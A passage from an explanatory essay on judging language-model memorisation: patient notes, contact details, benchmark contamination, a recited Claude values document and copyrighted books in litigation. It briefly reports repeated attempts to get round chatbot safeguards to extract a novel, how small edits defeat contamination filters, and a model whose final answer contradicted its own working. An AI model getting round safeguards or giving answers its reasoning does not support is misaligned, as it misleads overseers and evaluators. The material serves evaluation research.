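The most important result is the jump in the last row, since public details gave an attacker almost nothing. With the appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. The AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The last column is better evidence of memorisation than these AUROC scores because it accounts for what the model could infer anyway.

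When the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time. This figure depends on the test group, in which about half the patients had had an abortion. In the training data as a whole, the share was about 8%. At that share, with the same rates of true and false disclosures, about 80% of the model's attributions would be right. An attacker could still do serious damage with disclosures of that accuracy, and false ones can hurt patients too.

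These results are close to a worst case. Every patient in the training data had at least one of the six diagnoses, the notes contained names, and the model was trained on each note three times. Doctors also copy text from one note to the next, and 37.5% of the stretches that were both clinically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Stibbe and colleagues found much weaker memorisation, which is compatible with these results because their model was far smaller and learned from de-identified codes instead of text.

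Ronaghi and colleagues also divided the memorised text by content. When the prompt was the appointment details, 36% of the memorised tokens were standard wording, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient didn't have. The share was about 87.5% in the part of the note that reviews the body's systems. A labeller should therefore split a long match into parts before classifying it. If the whole note gets a single label, "harmful" would overstate the exposure, and "boilerplate", chosen because most of the text is standard, could hide a sentence about HIV.

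### The same address in two contexts

Suppose a physiotherapist works at 14 Mill Lane and lists the address on the practice's website. A woman who has left a violent partner lives in the flat upstairs, and her hospital record gives the same address. The practice wants a model to output "14 Mill Lane" when someone asks for the physiotherapist, but outputting it after the woman's name could put her in danger. A detector that matches only the address can't distinguish the two cases.

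The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, explains the difference. It defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the expectations of the setting in which people shared it, rather than as secrecy. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms people shared it. The woman gave her address to the hospital so that it could treat her and write to her. A doctor can pass it to an ambulance crew within those terms, but a model that gives it to her former partner breaks them.

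The theory also explains why information from a public source, such as the beekeeper's case report, can be harmful when a model repeats it to a neighbour.

One objection is that the theory judges a particular disclosure, but a labeller sees only a passage. The same model may serve both a doctor and a stranger, and there is still little agreement about what people may expect of a model trained on their records.

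This limits the theory's use for labelling, but the evaluator can reduce the problem by naming the people who will have access to the model and judging the passage for the least trusted of them. The evaluator would then label passages differently for a model that only the treating hospital's staff can use than for a public chatbot. If the hospital later opens its model to the public, the evaluator has to label the passages again.

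### Which contact details models memorise

Contact details are easier to test than diagnoses because each has one correct form. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* used 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the public training data of the Pythia models. The researchers gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before an item and checked whether it continued with the exact item. The version with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6%:

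| Kind of detail | Share reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers without a country code | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with +1 | 4.9% |

The percentages for phone numbers correspond to only about six numbers, so the difference between the last two rows means little. The gap between emails and phone numbers is more convincing. An area code alone often shows roughly where someone lives, and the models were about five times as likely to reproduce an area code as a full phone number.

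The researchers' phone number detector marked, in the training data, about 1.28 million possible US numbers without a country code, but from a manual check they estimated that only about 278,000 were real. One false match was 2147483647, a value well known to programmers that begins with the area code for Dallas. A raw count of phone numbers in a model's output could be similarly inflated.

Email addresses may be easier to reproduce because they are easier to guess. If a prompt mentions Anna Keller of Riverside Clinic, a model can put together her work address from her name and the clinic's without having seen it. It would be much less likely to guess that her private address begins with "bluefinch83".

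Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of this guessing occurs. They tested three models on emails and phone numbers in 32 languages, and scored each item from 0 to 1 by how much of it the prompt revealed. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the emails and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The emails it reproduced had an average score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for the others. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many successful cases, the prompt contained a fax number or an extension that differed from the phone number by only a digit or two. Among items that scored below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero.

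They also gave the models a person's name and asked for the email address. About 80% of the correct answers were Gmail addresses, most of them similar to the person's name. When they asked for contact details without naming anyone, the models produced a few real ones, but these often included general addresses beginning with "info" or "service". Offices want people to use such addresses, so a labeller has no reason to call them harmful.

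Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the memorisation of personal details. Their results support this for tests that don't account for hints in the prompt, and the 19.6% for emails in the Pythia study comes from such a test. But a strong hint doesn't prove that the model guessed. It could have memorised Anna Keller's work address and also been able to guess it, and the test wouldn't show which it did. Luo and colleagues also studied only what models learn in pretraining, but the patients' details in the medical study came from fine-tuning.

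For a contact detail, the labeller should first remove the hints from the prompt and try again. If the model still produces a private person's phone number, the labeller has good evidence of memorisation and should label the passage harmful. If the model produces the number only when the prompt contains nearly all the digits, the person who wrote the prompt already had most of the information.

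## Judging benchmark answers and other traces of a dataset

A memorised passage can be harmful even if it reveals no one's private information. Suppose a medical exam asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and offers vitamins A, C, D and K. A doctor may need to know that vitamin C prevents scurvy, but the choice of A, D and K as wrong answers is specific to the exam. A model that has memorised those wrong answers has probably memorised the rest of the question too, perhaps with the right answer, so Li and colleagues have good reason to class reproduced answer options as harmful.

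The main harm is to the test. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and a model that has memorised some of the answers scores higher than its ability deserves:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

Here m is the share of questions whose answers the model has memorised, and a is its accuracy on the rest. If m is 10% and a is 60%, the score is 64%. A model that has memorised none of the answers and scores 62% would rank lower, and a hospital that relied on the ranking would choose the worse model.

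Memorised questions may also be a sign that a model is repeating answers instead of learning the subject. It might recognise the wording of an exam question and give the right diagnosis, then fail with a patient who has the same disease but describes the symptoms differently. A failure to learn is harder to establish than an inflated score, because a model can memorise a question and also learn from it.

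*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) directly measured how contamination affects scores. The researchers trained models on web text mixed with varying numbers of copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies. Even a single copy brought the models' prediction error below the estimated minimum for any amount of training on clean text. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the effects may differ in size in the models that hospitals or programmers use.

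### Supplying a missing answer option

Most answer options are far too short for a 30-token match, so Li and colleagues removed one option from each training question they tested, showed the model the other three, and counted how often it supplied the missing one. An output is an exact match if it is identical to the removed option and a relaxed match if it contains that option. If the removed option was "vitamin K", the output "Another option is vitamin K" is only a relaxed match.

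These are the exact-match rates on MedMCQA:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase | Share of the final rate already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 14.22% | 20.99% | 6.77 points | 68% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 11.27% | 16.50% | 5.23 points | 68% |

The increases are too large to be sampling noise, since each rate comes from 100 draws of 100 questions. But the model had already reached about two thirds of each final rate before the researchers trained it on any exam questions, and there are several possible reasons for that.

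The models may have seen the questions earlier. MedMCQA is public, and the developers of Llama 3 and gpt-oss-20B have not released their training data, so nobody outside the companies can rule this out.

Medical knowledge could produce much of the same result. Each question has four options, so about a quarter of the removed options are correct answers. A model that gave 57% of the correct answers in the exam's exact words, and never matched a wrong option, would score 14.25%, close to Llama 3's score before fine-tuning. Those matches would be medical facts produced through ordinary competence, not traces of the dataset.

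Wrong options can also be guessable, because people who write exam questions tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. After vitamins A, C and D, only a few vitamins are left to try, and after stages I, II and III of a disease, almost anyone would write "stage IV". Fine-tuning on thousands of questions teaches a model this pattern, along with the usual length and wording of an option, so the rate could rise without the model storing any particular question.

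The study's second baseline shows that a model can sometimes succeed without having seen the tests. LLaMA-Chat, whose training data are known not to include them, supplied 6.04% of the missing options on one of the two exam benchmarks and 2.80% on the other. It is older and weaker than Llama 3, so these rates probably underestimate how many Llama 3 could guess.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used a stricter version of the test on six models, with 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. It removed only wrong options and told the model which answer was correct, so a model could not succeed just by answering the question. However, the paper puts the rate expected by chance at about 0%, on the grounds that a model with no exposure has no basis for reconstructing the wording of a wrong option. That would be true if the options were random text, but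 a model can make an informed guess at their wording.

The paper's main measure makes guessing even easier, because it counts an output as a match if it shares at least half its tokens with the missing option. If each word is one token, "vitamin E" would match "vitamin K". The paper also blanks the longest content word in each question and asks the model to fill it in. In "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?" that word is "deficiency", which most readers could supply. The paper flags a question as contaminated if the model passes either test, so some flagged questions may be merely predictable.

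### The control that would separate the explanations

As with unseen hospital notes, held-out questions from the same benchmark show what a model can produce without having stored it. To estimate what fine-tuning added, an evaluator should run the missing-option test on both sets of questions, before and after fine-tuning:

stored options = increase on training questions − increase on held-out questions

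Suppose, hypothetically, that Llama 3's rate on held-out questions rose from 13.5% to 18.0%. Of the 6.77-point increase on the training questions, 4.5 points would reflect medical knowledge and the habits of question writers, and the remaining 2.3 or so would be attributed to stored options. If the held-out rate didn't rise at all, the whole 6.77 points would probably be memorisation. If it rose by 7 points, there would be no sign that fine-tuning had stored any options.

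Li and colleagues did not run this control. They removed options only from training questions, although they had suitable questions in MedQA's test set and MedMCQA's validation set, which they used to measure the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Their result is compatible with the models having stored the options for anywhere from none to several thousand of the 183,000 MedMCQA questions.

Testing on held-out questions can't explain why Llama 3 supplied 14.22% of the missing options before fine-tuning. MedMCQA's validation set is public too, so a model that saw the training questions during pretraining may well have seen the validation questions. To check for earlier exposure, the evaluator needs questions in the same style that examiners wrote after the model's training ended. If Llama 3 also supplied about 14% of the missing options in those questions, earlier exposure wouldn't be needed to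 explain the original result.

Until someone runs these controls, a labeller can judge options by how distinctive they are. Reproducing "Vitamin K" is weak evidence that the model has stored the option, but reproducing a long option with the exam's misspelling is strong evidence, because neither medical knowledge nor a question writer's habits would predict the mistake. The labeller should also set aside correct answers, because they are beneficial if a doctor needs the fact.

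### One model fine-tuned in two ways

The clearest evidence of exam memorisation in the medical study comes from longer matches. The fine-tuned PMC-LLaMA released by its original developers reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens for 18.20% of MedQA passages, compared with 3.00% for the copy that Li and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

Both rates should include text that such a model could easily guess, so most of the 15.20-point difference probably comes from how the two teams trained the model. With longer prefixes, the released model's rate exceeded 40%. It also failed to follow other instructions and generated repetitive or invented text. Li and colleagues associate these problems with overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it handles new ones badly.

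The comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference. Li and colleagues say their own fine-tuning used three passes through the questions and LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fewer passes, fewer adjustable parameters or a different mixture of training data could each reduce copying. The comparison does show that 18.20% shouldn't be treated as the usual result of training on MedQA. An evaluator should name the exact release when reporting a memorisation rate, since the rate can differ sixfold between two models with the same name and the same exam questions.

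It also gives some evidence that memorising test items goes with poor learning, but only in an extreme case. The fine-tuned Llama 3 doesn't provide similar evidence, because its missing-option rate could rise through learning alone.

### Reproduced solutions to programming tasks

General models train on large parts of the public web, which includes many benchmarks and their solutions. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a fault and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it. The model passes if its changes to the code satisfy a set of tests it can't see. The programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, is public.

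OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of these, a Django task, the hidden tests required an option named "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the option and correctly linked it to Django 4.1.

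Recall especially helps on this benchmark because some of its tests are unfair. Software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. One test required a new function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A good programmer could fix the bug and still fail by choosing another name, while a model that remembers the original fix may pass. Top scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and stopped reporting the scores.

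To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from late 2025: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 attempts to get the same details from the other models. Another model rated how much new information each answer contained. OpenAI also checked the most serious cases for signs that GPT-5 had revealed the solution in its prompt. Its researchers then read the examples they published.

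Those examples differ in strength:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a fault description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It produced the repair's new condition exactly, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. Much of the rest follows from the hint.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But these are the lines that the repair deleted, so they had already appeared in the source code of Astropy, a library for astronomers. The model may have learned them there.
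- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It described the fault and produced the repair, which changed the end of the same search pattern in two places. A programmer who knew of the fault could easily write that repair, but the number alone doesn't reveal what the fault was.

All three outputs are good evidence that the models had stored something about these projects. They don't show that a model had trained on SWE-bench itself, because Django's code, release notes and bug reports are also public outside the benchmark. Where the models saw the material makes little difference to the validity of the score. OpenAI also doesn't report what share of tasks was affected, so readers can't estimate how many points memorisation added to any model's score.

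A programmer who uses Django benefits from a model that knows about "edit_only", and would be worse off if a developer removed that knowledge to protect a benchmark. The same passage is therefore beneficial for users and harmful as a dataset trace when the benchmark score matters. The simplest remedy is to change the test. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its search found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete gold patch.

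Anthropic tried to correct benchmark scores for memorisation. According to *SWE-bench*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude model read each patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The model gave weight to copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule searched for copied comments. If either check flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score.

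Comments are useful evidence because they can be worded in many ways, whereas correct code often has to take a particular form. Removing a task for every model ensures that all models are compared on the same questions. The estimated probability is the weak point because it is one model's estimate of what a competent programmer would write, not a direct measurement of what a model has stored.

### Filters and their limits

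Developers try to keep benchmarks out of training data. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it removed training documents containing five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tasks, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens and removed documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a benchmark.

Small changes can defeat this second filter. A 60-token question contains 41 runs of 20 tokens. Changing only the 20th and 40th tokens leaves just one matching run, about 2% of the total, so the document stays in the training data. Shilov and colleagues showed that such near-duplicates contribute substantially to memorisation.

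Anthropic found a likely result of such gaps in Claude Opus 4.5's answer to a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model had to find a probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator. In its working, it subtracted the empty set a second time and ended with 27,903 + 32,768. That sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer (from the fraction 109/128). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right about once in a thousand times. Anthropic took the output as a sign of memorisation, and it searched the training data and found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had survived the filters.

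A mismatch between a model's working and its answer is useful evidence of memorisation because a labeller can spot it without access to the training data. The absence of a mismatch is only weak evidence against memorisation, since a model that has memorised a whole solution can also give correct working.

Automatic detectors seem to be even less dependable for models trained to reason at length. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a version of Llama 3.1 on benchmark questions, then continued with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. After 156 steps of reinforcement learning, three detectors meant to identify the contaminated questions had average AUROC scores of 54.7%, 52.9% and 47.3%, where guessing scores 50%. None was much better than guessing when reinforcement learning began,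 and since then the first had improved by about two points while the other two had got worse. A clean result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't seen the test.

### Canary strings

The long random string in BIG-bench is a canary string, a marker that the benchmark's creators introduced in 2022 so that developers could find and remove any document containing it. Other benchmarks adopted or extended it, and it also appears in blog posts about testing models.

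A model has practically no chance of guessing such a string. A model that produces the string correctly without seeing it in the prompt must have learned it from training text. *Reasons to care about canary strings* lists five models that have done so: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

It is less clear whether a model that reproduces the string was also trained on the test questions. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concluded from Gemini's output that Google had probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data. However, Google confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string. Instead, it removes text that contains the benchmark questions themselves. Gemini could therefore have learned the string from a blog post with no test questions in it. *Reasons to care about canary strings* objects that Google's method doesn't remove discussions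 of benchmarks, which developers would also want to exclude and can't easily find without the string.

The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is more puzzling because Anthropic says it removes documents containing the BIG-bench string. One possible explanation is unusual formatting, which the company reports can let benchmark documents past its filters.

The string is useless to an ordinary reader and doesn't answer any test question. The order of questions proposed earlier would class it as harmful because it belongs to a dataset, but "uninformative" fits better. The labeller should treat it as a reason to search for the benchmark's questions, and label any memorised questions separately. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have trained on copies of the questions with the string removed.

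### A document that shaped a model's character

In late 2025, Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, got the model to recite a document of about 14,000 tokens that described its intended values and personality. Weiss had noticed that the model sometimes referred to a section called "soul_overview", and suspected that the model had made it up. But when Weiss regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthesis.

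Models can repeat text they invented, so repetition alone doesn't show that a document is real. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that this text was based on a real document, in a statement quoted in full in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025). Askell wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL", meaning supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples of the desired output. Askell added that the recited versions weren't always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic later told Gizmodo that the text was an early version of what it now calls Claude's constitution, and not an official training document.

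In January 2026, Anthropic published the finished constitution under terms that let anyone reuse it. Zac and Drake, two Anthropic employees who shared the announcement, said the constitution contains almost everything in the recited document and is more than twice as long. *Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, including to produce data that helps Claude "learn and understand" it.

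The recital is hard to call harmful, because the document describes no private person and contains no test answers. In December 2025 it was unpublished, and a company may reasonably object when its product reveals an internal draft. But Anthropic said it had always planned to publish the constitution, and after January the objection was weak. Publication did not change the model, so a "harmful" label in December would have depended entirely on the document's status outside the model.

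The case for calling memorised text from Claude's constitution useful is stronger, but reciting the document is different from acting on it. Anthropic wants the document to influence how Claude behaves, and a model could follow every principle in it without being able to recite a paragraph. It could also recite the whole text and ignore it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow the constitution. Asking a model about its values is therefore an unreliable test, because it can score well by repeating a memorised answer, as it can on an exam. Observing what the model does in unfamiliar situations is a better test.

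The recital was useful to some readers. The public learned from it how Anthropic wanted Claude to behave nearly two months before the company told them, and researchers gained a rare confirmed case of a long text extracted by someone who didn't already have it. But most users didn't need it, so for a general assistant the best label is "uninformative", with a note that the text is useful to people who study the model. Even they now need to treat it as an old draft, and the published constitution is a better source on how Claude should behave today.

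## Judging copyrighted text

Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution, but many of the books, articles and songs in a model's training data belong to people who haven't given that permission. If a model recites the full lyrics of a recent song, the user gets what they asked for, but the songwriter may lose a sale or a licence fee. The three definitions in the medical study don't mention copyright, although clinical guidelines and journal articles can be copyrighted too.

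One of the questions proposed earlier is whether repeating a passage would break a rule, such as copyright. For copyright, the answer depends on the length of the match, but also on whether copyright still applies, how much of the work the passage makes up, whether the owner has licensed it, and the purpose of the quotation.

### Facts the words alone don't show

The same chapter recited by a model can need different labels in different countries, because copyright expires at different times. *The Great Gatsby*, published in 1925, has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021. George Orwell's *1984* entered the public domain in Britain that same year, because British copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death and Orwell died in 1950. In the United States, *1984* is protected until the end of 2044, because copyright on a book of that age lasts for 95 years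 after publication.

Length matters both in absolute terms and as a share of the work. An output of 43 words is about 4% of a 1,000-word article but 72% of a 60-word poem. The labeller should record both the word count and the share, since a small share of a long novel can still be several pages.

A licence may allow some uses of a text and not others. Permission to study a text, for example, does not include permission to recite it to customers. In the lawsuit over ChatGPT, the publishers say that OpenAI obtained a collection of more than 1.8 million *New York Times* articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the collection's licence covered only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the collection.

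Purpose matters because it helps determine whether copying is fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market, as OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* explains. No fixed number of words is always safe. Quoting two lines of a song in an answer about its imagery is much more likely to be fair use than reproducing the whole lyric without comment. The purpose depends on how the answer uses the stored text, so the labeller needs to see the whole output.

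Here is how some passages come out for a general assistant in the United States:

| Passage | Deciding fact | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter of *The Great Gatsby* | In the public domain | Beneficial |
| A chapter of *1984* | Still in copyright, and long | Harmful (rule) and beneficial |
| Two lines of a recent song in an answer about its meaning | Short, with comment | Beneficial |
| The whole lyric of that song | The entire work, without comment | Harmful (rule) and beneficial |
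| The copyright notice from a novel | Standard wording | Uninformative |

For copyrighted text, the label "Harmful (rule)" means that someone should check for permission before the model goes into use. The labeller does not have to decide whether a court would find infringement.

### How much of one book a model holds

Copyright law applies to particular works, so an average memorisation rate is of little use to a novelist. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* therefore measures memorisation book by book. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 of the nearly 200,000 books in Books3, a pirated collection. They drew 100 of the books at random and picked the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

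They took the first 100 tokens of each book, used the first 50 as the prefix, and calculated the probability that the model would continue with the other 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the test, until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping tests. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least one in a thousand, the threshold described earlier. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

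On this measure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 held about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, 49% of *The Alchemist* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Most of the 200 books had a coverage below 2%. Raising the required probability shows how easily the text comes out:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
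|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| LLaMA (65 billion) | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine how much of it a model memorises. Size doesn't fully explain the difference either, since DeepSeek V1 and Qwen 2.5 have versions about as large as Llama 3.1, but their coverage of *The Alchemist* was only 3.9% and 5.8%. Among Llama models of similar size, the newer ones generally memorised more of particular books than the older ones, which suggests that a developer's training choices make a large difference.

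When the researchers instead drew passages at random from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 could complete only about 0.6% of them. If all books were equally long, that average could mean the model had memorised 0.6% of every book, or all of six books in every thousand and none of the rest. The real distribution is between these two, but much closer to the second than a reader would guess from the average, since the model had memorised nearly all of *1984*.

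The two kinds of figure aren't quite comparable, because coverage is the more generous measure. Fifty tokens of English run to roughly 200 characters, so about 20 overlapping suffixes include any given character, and a single success is enough to cover it. That can't explain the gap, however, because coverage of *Sandman Slim* is less than 0.4%.

Longer prefixes extracted more text. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. To check whether long prefixes simply made the text easier to guess, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no suffix passed the threshold at any prefix length. In one of the novels, every other suffix fell short of the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion.

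Labellers can't assume that text a model reproduces from a copyrighted book is the author's own writing. Phi 4's developers didn't train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete text in four small parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These parts included verses from the King James Bible and a quotation from a speech by Barack Obama.

The test takes every prefix from the book itself, so high coverage also doesn't mean that someone without the book can extract it from the model. To see whether that was possible, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 only the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter*, then fed the model its own output. The program's only other help was to insert the next chapter number whenever the model would have stopped. The model produced nearly all of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of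 1. The researchers chose this model and book because the book was so heavily memorised, and they say that this case isn't representative of most of the books they tested.

### Twenty-four outputs in 20 million chats

In the New York case against OpenAI, the company's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim outputs, or 0.00012%, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in September. OpenAI repeated the figure in an October brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The longest verbatim passages the filing mentions had 29 and 43 words. In the parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI put the rate at 0.00007% at most, as MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026) reports.

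OpenAI also pointed out that the publishers' own experts had found similar rates, from 0.00011% down to 0.000002%. The lowest rate would amount to less than half a chat in the same 20 million, so the experts evidently searched other logs too. PPC Land mentions 68 alleged cases from 108 million conversations, across both sides' opening reports.

The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion filed in July, News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, and of deleting or replacing 10% of the 20 million. They argued that the resulting sample under-represents chats in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were complaining about routine practices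 and mischaracterising events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion was still pending in early September.

Replacing a tenth of the sample probably can't have hidden a very large number of cases. For the true count to be 240 instead of 24, the missing two million chats would have to contain 216 cases, a rate about 80 times that of the rest. The billions of other lost chats are harder to dismiss, because nobody can now check whether people using ChatGPT to get round a paywall were more likely than most users to delete their conversations, as they might have been.

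The publishers may have expected to find more. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) noted that the publishers' expert had predicted relevant outputs in 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats. But the prediction and the count of 24 measure different things, because an output can be relevant to the case without being verbatim, for instance if it closely summarises an article.

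A more basic difficulty is that OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. Chats recorded with the filter in place show how often protected text reached users, but the model might have produced it much more often without the filter. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

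### Why chat logs and extraction tests disagree

Suppose users ask for the text of a protected article in 200 of 20 million chats, the model can recite half of those articles, and the company's safeguards stop three out of four attempts. The logs will then contain 25 verbatim outputs, almost exactly the number OpenAI reported, even though the model has memorised half of the requested articles. If nobody had asked, the count would probably have been close to zero, however much the model had memorised.

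The chat rate depends on what users want, what the model has memorised and what the safeguards let through. An extraction test is meant to isolate memorisation, and OpenAI also reported results from such tests. Its expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. With over 9,400 prompts designed to force regurgitation of 19 other works, the model reproduced 2.3% of their content on average. OpenAI says the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial text from fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with an average of under 4.4% of each.

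Compared with the chat logs, these are better evidence that OpenAI's models hold little of most news articles. But a small share of a huge archive can still be a lot of text. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of those would be roughly 157,000.

Results for one company's chatbot don't carry over to another's. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, describes an experiment in which Stanford researchers tried to extract the first *Harry Potter* novel from four commercial systems:

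| System | Share of the book | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No attempt to get round safeguards; cost $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Cost $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | About 4% | 5,179 attempts |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of a chapter, so its 4% may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. Rijo also notes that a chatbot with web access can copy text from a page without having memorised it, so testers should switch off web search when measuring what a model has memorised.

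Which measure matters depends on the question. The law professor Matthew Sag supports OpenAI's approach, arguing in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should look at a model's outputs under realistic conditions to judge how far a use transforms the original. That seems right for deciding whether readers are using ChatGPT instead of paying for a newspaper. It is much less reassuring to a novelist if a stranger could extract most of their book for $2.44, even if hardly anyone has yet done so. However, there are easier ways to pirate *Harry Potter*, and a user who makes thousands of attempts to extract a text bears some of the responsibility for the copy.

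### When the model itself is a copy

If a model contains a copy of a novel, the copyright owner might have a claim against whoever distributes the model, even if no user ever asks for the novel. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, examine when this applies under US law. Courts have never had to decide whether something counts as a copy if it only might produce the work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to take a practical view and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this outcome unsatisfying as policy but the most likely under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in several such cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

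This practical test is narrower than Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation, which allows reconstruction by any means. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 would presumably meet the test, since a few words are enough to start the whole book, but *Sandman Slim* would not. *Beloved* is a hard case, because a person who supplies 800 tokens of the novel to get the next 50 must already have most of it. Evaluators should therefore record the length of the prompt and the number of attempts as well as the result.

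In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights. Lemley and Cooper report that the court found a copy of protected song lyrics in ChatGPT itself, and held that reproducing the lyrics in its outputs was also infringement. The case was still under appeal on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. By then, the same court had also ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music, but that decision wasn't final either.

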